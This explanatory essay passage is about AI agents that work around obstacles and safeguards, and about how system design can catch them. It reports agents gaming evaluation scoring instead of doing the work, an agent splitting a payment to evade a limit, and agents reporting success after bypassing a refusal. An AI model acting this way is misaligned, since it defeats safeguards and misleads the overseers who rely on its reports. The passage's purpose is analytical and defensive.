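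Whether improvising is worthwhile depends on how often an obstacle is there for a reason. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 obstacles a year, of which 990 are faults and 10 are safeguards, and getting past a fault saves someone an hour. Bypassing every obstacle is worthwhile if the harm from bypassing a safeguard is equivalent to less than 99 lost hours on average. If engineers fix all but 90 of the faults, the agent saves only 90 hours, and the limit falls to 9 hours per safeguard. As a company's systems improve, safeguards make up a larger share of the remaining obstacles, so an agent that always looks for a way around becomes less useful overall even if its behavior hasn't changed.

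Improvised solutions can also look like successes. According to Metavert, METR found that at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate because the agents had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. The problem was so severe for GPT-5.6 Sol that METR could not give a reliable time horizon. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. A company that recorded only whether its agents had finished their tasks could not detect such cheating, just as a hospital cannot tell from its scan records that nurses are scanning bar codes on the doorjamb.

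Making agents stop at every obstacle would remove this danger, but also much of their advantage over scripts. It could overwhelm the people who have to answer, as Waymo's confirmation requests did. A better approach is to put the most important limits outside the agent, as the Simplex architecture does. The payment system could add up all payments for the same invoice and refuse the second half, whatever led the agent to split it. Such a limit works only for actions that someone has thought to restrict, so the designer again has to anticipate what might go wrong, though not every way an agent might cause it.

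Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but an agent that works around a refusal and then reports success makes its failure hard to see. The surrounding software can expose some of these failures by recording every action it refuses and alerting a person when the agent gets the same result another way.
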